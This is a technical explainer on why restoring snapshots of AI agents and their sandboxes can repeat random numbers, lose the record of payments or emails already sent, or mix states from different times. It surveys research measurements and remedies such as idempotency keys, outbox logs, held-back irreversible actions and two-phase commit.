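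Getting new random numbers from the operating system wasn't a reliable remedy at the time, because the snapshot also includes the state of the kernel's random number generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases in which Linux produced identical bits each time it resumed from the same snapshot.

### How restored machines get fresh randomness

Current systems fix the kernel's random number generator by notifying the guest that it has been restored. When Firecracker loads a snapshot, it writes a new random 16-byte identifier into the guest's memory and alerts the guest. Linux has mixed this identifier into its generator since version 5.18, as Firecracker's documentation explains. This change comes from a patch by Donenfeld (2022), which covers both copied and rolled-back virtual machines.

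Many programs, however, have their own generators, which they seed from the kernel once and then use for speed. Reseeding the kernel doesn't change these. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper from Amazon, concludes that a cloud provider and its customer can each follow good practice and still end up with an insecure combination. It proposes, among other things, letting programs mark parts of their memory for Linux to erase before a snapshot. A generator would then reseed if its state had been erased.

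The newer VMClock device has a counter that changes whenever a machine starts from a snapshot. Before drawing a random number, a program can compare the counter with the last value it read. According to Chalios, who added this feature to Firecracker's documentation in 2026, the new value is available as soon as the processors resume, so there is no gap like the one attackers used against Apache. AWS also distributes a version of the OpenSSL encryption library patched for use with snapshots.

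None of this replaces random values that a program has already generated. If the agent created a password or an encryption key before the snapshot, every copy has it. AWS advises developers to create such values only after a machine has started from the snapshot, and to reset any that already exist.

DeltaBox needs a different signal because it usually restores processes inside a virtual machine that keeps running, so the machine doesn't get a new identifier. The rollback doesn't affect the kernel's generator, but a generator in the copied process may start again from its old state. Linux already lets a program mark memory that should be blank in a newly created copy of its process. This would help with DeltaBox's fast method, but not necessarily when DeltaBox restores a process from a CRIU image.

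Repeated randomness can also waste work without any attacker. E2B suggests starting several sandboxes from one snapshot to explore different approaches, and DeltaBox can start 64 copies at once. Suppose each copy continues a random search that has a 10% chance of finding a good design. If the copies draw independent numbers, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.999

If they all draw the same numbers and nothing else differs, they run the same search 64 times, and the chance is still 10%. Each copy on its own meets the statistical standard because it has the same odds as the original would have had, so one can detect the fault only by looking at the copies together.

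An exact copy of the virtual machine would repeat the same random numbers, so the kernel reseeds its generator after a restore. As with the sampler's lost draws, an ordinary restore loses nothing important from this change. But Firecracker triggers the reseeding by writing a new identifier even when only one copy will ever run, so a program that takes its random numbers from the kernel won't repeat its earlier draws. A developer who needs an exact replay has to suppress the reseeding or record the numbers, and should keep the replayed copy off the network so that nobody can exploit the repeated keys.

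## Losing the record of a payment that has already gone through

Even a perfect snapshot of a virtual machine covers only that machine. If the agent has paid someone since the snapshot was taken, restoring it erases the agent's record of the payment, but the recipient still has the money.

### An invoice paid twice

Suppose the shop from the price-page job owes a supplier €1,200. The owner approves the payment, the harness saves a checkpoint, and the agent sends the payment order to the bank. The bank makes the payment, but the agent's server crashes before the bank's reply arrives.

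| Time | Event | Agent's state | Shop's bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness saves a checkpoint | Invoice approved, not yet paid | €5,000 |
| 10:01 | The agent sends the order and the bank carries it out | Waiting for the reply | €3,800, one payment |
| 10:02 | The agent's server crashes | Lost | €3,800, one payment |
| 10:05 | The operator restores the checkpoint | Invoice approved, not yet paid | €3,800, one payment |
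| 10:06 | The agent sends the order again | Invoice paid | €2,600, two payments |

At 10:05 the agent is in exactly the state it was in at 10:00, and paying the invoice is the correct next step from that state. A more complete checkpoint would not have helped, because at 10:00 there was no payment to record. Even without a badly timed crash, the record of the payment would be lost if the agent received the reply and worked for another hour, and the operator then restored the 10:00 checkpoint to undo some other mistake.

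### A model of what a restore puts together

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues express the recovery boundary as a formula. Let K be the set of components inside the boundary, sᵢ the saved state of component i, and W(t) the state of the outside world at time t. If the operator restores the checkpoint at time t, the result is

X = (sᵢ for each component in K; ρⱼ for each component outside K; W(t))

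where ρⱼ is whatever state an uncovered component happens to be in after the restore, newer or older than the checkpoint. X can therefore combine states from three different times. In the invoice example K includes every component, so nothing is left over for ρⱼ, but X still joins the agent of 10:00 to the bank of 10:05.

A recovery is sound in this model if everything it carries over could belong to one uninterrupted run. Wu and colleagues list five ways in which it can fail:

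- Missing internal state: the checkpoint leaves out a component that the agent needs later.
- Mismatched internal state: the restored components come from different moments.
- A changed outside world: the agent relies on something that was true at the checkpoint and no longer is. For example, it sends confidential documents to a saved list of employees, one of whom has since left the company.
- Divergent replay: the agent repeats a step and gets a different result.
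- Unrecorded external effects: the agent has done something outside the recovery boundary, and the restore removes its record of having done it.

The mismatch Cline allows between files and conversation is more dangerous when the conversation records a security check. Suppose an agent fixes a security hole in a file, tests the fix, and notes in the conversation that the tests passed. If a restore brings back the conversation from after the tests but the file from before the fix, the agent may submit the file with the hole still in it.

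Divergent replay may seem harmless, since an agent loses no work when it loses its future random draws. But that argument assumes that the restore has nothing to do with the draw it throws away. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a random selection of tests before releasing a program. Suppose the selection catches a certain defect 80% of the time. One run lets the defect through with a probability of 20%. If the system crashes whenever the tests fail, before it has saved the result, and the operator restores it each time, the chance that the defect gets through within five attempts is

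1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Each attempt has the correct odds, but the restores discard only the failures.

### How often these failures occur

To measure how common the five failures are, Wu and colleagues collected 347 task traces, 241 from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which includes work with databases and a simulated household. They ran each task under five checkpointing systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. The systems were LangGraph, Hermes, Cline, E2B and CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents that saves its own records of their progress. In each run, the researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the later steps where necessary.

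| System | Missing internal state | Mismatched internal state | Changed outside world | Divergent replay | Unrecorded external effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

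E2B's snapshots of the whole sandbox removed both internal failures, as expected from a checkpoint that captures files and memory at the same moment. They didn't prevent changes in the outside world or divergent replay, in which sampling and rounding can lead the model to a different next step.

Wu and colleagues counted missing internal state if a component came back in a different version and the difference could affect the outcome, even if it didn't. They counted divergent replay if any of three repetitions changed a result that mattered. The percentages therefore don't measure how often tasks failed, and many of the counted runs would probably still have finished the task. The Crab experiments are a better guide to task failure because they measured whether recovered runs passed their tests.

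The systems also saved at different times, so the table isn't a ranking. CrewAI has a zero for a changed outside world, for example, because it saved at the start of a task, before the agent had learned anything about the world that could go out of date. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call.

The 2.3% figure for unrecorded external effects mainly reflects the choice of tasks. Most involve local files, databases or simulated environments, and few make lasting changes to an outside service. A manual check also found that the automatic analysis missed about a tenth of these cases, so the true number is closer to 44 than to the 40 reported. An agent that pays invoices all day would have this problem far more often, but we can't estimate how much more often from this survey.

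### Words whose meaning shifts after a restore

A saved context can become wrong even if none of its words change. In the saved states, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depends on when or where someone reads them. The most common were "now" (222 times), "current state" (178), "this environment" (87) and "currently" (83).

Suppose the agent notes at 10:00 that the account "currently" has enough money for the invoice. A server that restores this note the next morning can rebuild exactly the same keys and values, so the model's state is correct. But "currently" now refers to a different day, when the balance may be too low. A note that the balance was €5,000 at 10:00 on 3 December would still be true, and an agent that also knows today's date can tell that the figure is old.

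These counts include harmless uses and average fewer than one expression per run. Still, asking an agent to write down times, version numbers and names is an easy precaution.

### Why neither order of paying and recording works

The double payment seems to come from saving the record too late, but saving it before paying can cause the payment to be skipped. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows, of which 30 made a payment, 31 sent a message, and 35 created or changed some other resource. They injected a failure between the action and the record, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. When the workflow acted first, 90 of the 96 recoveries failed, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded first, 93 failed, typically because the restored workflow skipped an action that had never happened.

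The researchers put every failure in the gap, so these rates don't show how often real crashes fall there. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments a day, the gap lasts one second each time, and the server crashes once a day at a random moment. The chance that a crash falls in a gap is then

100 / 86,400 ≈ 0.0012

A single agent would pay twice about once every two and a half years, but a company with a thousand such agents would make a double payment about once a day. Real crashes may also cluster in the gap, since programs often fail while waiting for another company's server.

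No reordering of the steps can close the gap between making a payment and recording it. The agent could crash just before the bank carries out the payment order or just after. No reply has reached the agent in either case, so its disk contains the same data, and any recovery program that reads only the disk must make the same choice. If it pays, the supplier receives the money twice after the later crash, and if it doesn't, the supplier receives nothing after the earlier one. Writing "about to pay" before sending the order and "paid" after the reply doesn't help, because both crashes happen between the two notes.

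*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that controls when an agent's actions take effect, uses an argument of the same form. A safeguard can't reliably tell a permitted history from a forbidden one if it has the same information about both. Here, the bank has the missing information, so any remedy must either get the bank to cooperate, for example by recognizing a repeated order, or make a new check of what the bank has done.

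### Consistent snapshots and the output commit problem

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language model agents existed. In *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport (1985) asked how several processes without a shared clock can record a joint state. In one of their examples, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If we record the sender while it has the token, and the channel between the processes after the token enters it, the combined record contains two tokens. If we record the channel before the token enters it, and the sender after the token leaves, the record contains none.

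For a consistent record, the condition is

n = n′

where n is the number of messages sent before we record the sender, and n′ is the number sent before we record the channel. After the restore at 10:05, the agent's state contains no payment order, while the bank has received one. In effect, the shop's €1,200 exists twice, once as money still to be spent and once as money already spent.

Chandy and Lamport solve the recording problem with a message called a marker. A process records its state and then sends a marker along each outgoing channel before any other message. When another process receives its first marker, it records its state too. Messages that arrive on a channel after a process has recorded its state, but before that channel's marker, count as in transit.

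The method works only if every process takes part, because a process can record its own state and messages, but "it can record nothing else". The processes in a sandbox can do this, or Firecracker can pause them all at once. A bank won't record its state for one customer's agent, let alone return to that state when the agent crashes.

Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, define the outside world as whatever cannot roll back. A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has handed out. They call a system's state consistent if every message it records as received is also recorded as sent.

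This definition separates the two errors in the ordering test. If the agent pays first and loses the record, the bank has received an order that was never sent according to the agent's state, which is impossible in an uninterrupted run. The usual fix is to roll back the receiver too, but the bank won't do that. If the agent records first and crashes before sending, its state includes an order that the bank hasn't received. This is consistent because the order could still be on its way. The harness can repair this error by sending the order again, if the bank ignores duplicates.

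The survey also describes the output commit problem. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state it is sending from after any later failure. One way is to log every event whose result can't be computed from the earlier state, so that the system can replay these events in sequence. For an agent, they include the sampled tokens, the tool results and the user's messages. If the harness saves all of them before the payment order is sent, the restored agent produces the same order with the same reference number. The saved record doesn't show whether the bank received the order, but the agent can resend it exactly or check with the bank.

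### Making a repeated order harmless

Many payment services let the sender attach an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same if the sender repeats the request. The service stores the key with its reply. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored reply and moves no money. In the invoice example, the agent would receive the reply it missed at 10:01 when it sent the second order at 10:06.

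The bank has to offer such keys and remember them for long enough. If it deleted them after a day, an agent that resumed after a two-week pause could still pay twice. The agent also has to send the same key again, which ordinary programs do more reliably than language models. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that recognized repeated keys. In all 10 trials where the agent was restored to a point before the transfer, the bank paid twice because the model, which chose the key itself, wrote a new one. None of the 10 trials without a restore produced a duplicate payment.

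Ten trials are few, but the result is expected because a newly generated random identifier will almost never match the old one. The harness can avoid the problem by computing the key from facts that don't change, such as the invoice number and the owner's approval. The harness can also save the order's tokens, which include the key, before sending the order.

A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated approval service. When the service checked only that an approval was genuine, it accepted a used one in both trials. When it kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. Here too, the protection depends on a record that the restore can't change.

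Developers can't assume that their framework handles this. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees each tool call takes effect exactly once. Users had reported repeated emails with CrewAI and repeated charges with n8n, a tool for automating office work.

### Holding actions back

A system can avoid some of these errors by delaying actions that nobody can undo. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort an agent's actions into three classes:

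- Reversible actions, such as a hotel booking that the agent can cancel, happen at once.
- Bufferable actions, such as changes to local files, wait in a temporary area.
- Irreversible actions, such as emails and bank transfers, wait until the whole group of related steps is ready to become final.

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then writes a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the unsent email.

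Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, because the job failed, timed out or otherwise had to stop. Without protection, all 500 went out. A system that tried to compensate afterwards sent 400, one that restored checkpoints and tried again sent 200, and Atomix sent none. All the systems delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods also sent no invalid emails but needed more code for each tool. The result depends on correct labels, as Atomix sent 300 when the researchers gave the email the wrong class.

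Atomix has almost no advantage over checkpoint replay on tasks without such actions. The researchers made tool calls fail with a probability of 30% in 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Atomix finished 17 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay finished 16. A developer who tested only on tasks like these might conclude that restoring checkpoints is good enough.

While Atomix holds an action back, the agent receives only a notice that the action is queued, so it can't yet use information from the reply, such as a transfer's confirmation number. When Atomix releases the action, the provider may still carry it out before Atomix has recorded it, and Atomix's guarantee excludes such cases. If a job ends with two irreversible actions, the first may go out and the second fail.

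### Transactions and compensating actions

A transaction can prevent this loss if every participant supports it. IBM's *Transaction management systems on z/OS* describes the usual method, two-phase commit. A coordinator asks all the participants whether they are ready. If they all are, it records the decision to commit and tells them to make their changes final. If any participant is not ready, they all undo their changes.

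The changes become final when the coordinator records its decision. If the coordinator crashes later, it can read the decision and send it out again, and a participant that has said it is ready must be able to either commit or abort. One record therefore settles both the agent's state and the bank's. But the bank has to agree to be a participant and keep the money reserved while it waits for the decision. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that arbitrary web services and mail servers don't support this, and that software on the agent's side can't add it for them.

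A compensating action is an attempt to repair the damage, for example by asking for a refund. The supplier may refuse, charge a fee or take weeks to return the money, and the shop may miss another payment in the meantime. Compensation can also fail for technical reasons. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensation fail with a probability of 30%, 43 of 600 Atomix transactions left effects that were not undone. Atomix reported all 43 correctly, so a person could have dealt with them.

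To compensate for an action, the agent also has to know that the action happened. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that asks a cloud service for a new password-like credential and crashes before saving the credential's identifier. After the restore, the agent asks for another credential and uses that one. The first credential remains valid, and the agent will never cancel it because it has no record of it.

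### Logs outside the recovery boundary

A record of external actions is more useful if restoring a checkpoint can't roll it back. If the operator returns to the 10:00 checkpoint an hour after the payment, a separate log still contains the bank's reply, and the harness can give the agent that reply instead of paying again.

Cordon keeps outgoing actions in an outbox, with their recipients, contents, idempotency keys and status. If the system crashes, unsent actions stay in the outbox. If Cordon has sent an action but has no confirmed result, it sends the action again only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Without that evidence, it marks the action for an audit or for compensation. Chen and colleagues tested rollback with five scripted failures, and the restored job could continue in all 15 trials. These tests only measured whether local files were recovered, so they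 don't show how well Cordon would handle a real bank.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a similar rule. The system records the intended action before it contacts a provider. If it crashes before the outcome is confirmed, the action's status remains "unknown". The system may look for a receipt if the provider offers a way to find one, but it never treats a missing reply as meaning that nothing happened.

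Such logs keep a payment from being forgotten, but they cannot replace a missing reply from the bank. If the program that keeps the log crashes while waiting for that reply, it has no record of whether the payment went through, just as the agent had none. The log still shows which payment is in doubt, so that someone can check it.

The system must also determine whether a new action repeats an old one. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second language model compare each action after a restore with the log. If only details such as the time or the reference number differ, the agent gets the old reply. If the recipient or the amount differs, the system blocks the action until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. They haven't built this yet, and they warn that the second model could make mistakes. Two orders of €1,200 to the same supplier could be one payment sent twice, or the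 rent for March and April. An invoice number in the order would settle this more reliably than a model's judgment. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) presents machine-checked rules for resuming and tests them on five frameworks and three kinds of storage.

### Checking the world again

The restored agent can also check the bank account before it pays. This needs no special payment service, and it is the main way to catch changes that the agent did not make. For example, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand while the agent was down, and a log of the agent's own actions would not include that payment.

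But the agent has to know that it should look. Its restored context shows an approved, unpaid invoice and no sign that any time has passed. The harness should therefore add a line giving the time of the checkpoint, the time of the restore, and a warning that later actions may already have taken effect. Adding this line changes the context, so the agent no longer meets the exact standard, but it is much more likely to meet the task standard.

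Finding no record of a payment is weaker evidence than finding one. If the bank takes ten minutes to process an order, an agent that checks after five may find nothing and pay a second time. To avoid this, it has to wait until the first order would have appeared, or ask the bank whether an order with that reference number is still pending.

The world can also change between the check and the action. To catch this, Atomix gives each resource a version number that goes up with every change. If the number has changed since the agent read the resource, Atomix cancels the job's remaining actions and starts again from the new state. In a test with four agents working on the same customer orders, this prevented every conflict. When the system instead locked an order only during each separate tool call, there were about five conflicts per run. But Atomix counts only changes that pass through it.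 The outside service would have to check for other changes itself, for example by accepting a payment only if the invoice is still open.

### When nobody can say what happened

Sometimes there is neither cooperation nor anything to observe. Suppose an agent sends a text message through a service that keeps no records, and crashes before it gets a reply. The operator can then only choose the less costly error. If q is the probability that the message went out, D the cost of sending it twice and M the cost of not sending it at all, the agent should send it again if

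q · D < (1 − q) · M

A duplicate appointment reminder may cost €1 in annoyance, and a missed appointment €50. Even if there is a 90% chance that the first reminder was sent, sending another has an expected cost of €0.90, against €5 for doing nothing. For the supplier's invoice, the duplicate is the more expensive mistake. If recovering a double payment costs €100 in work and a late payment costs €40, and the first payment is as likely as not to have gone through, it is better to wait and have the owner call the supplier.
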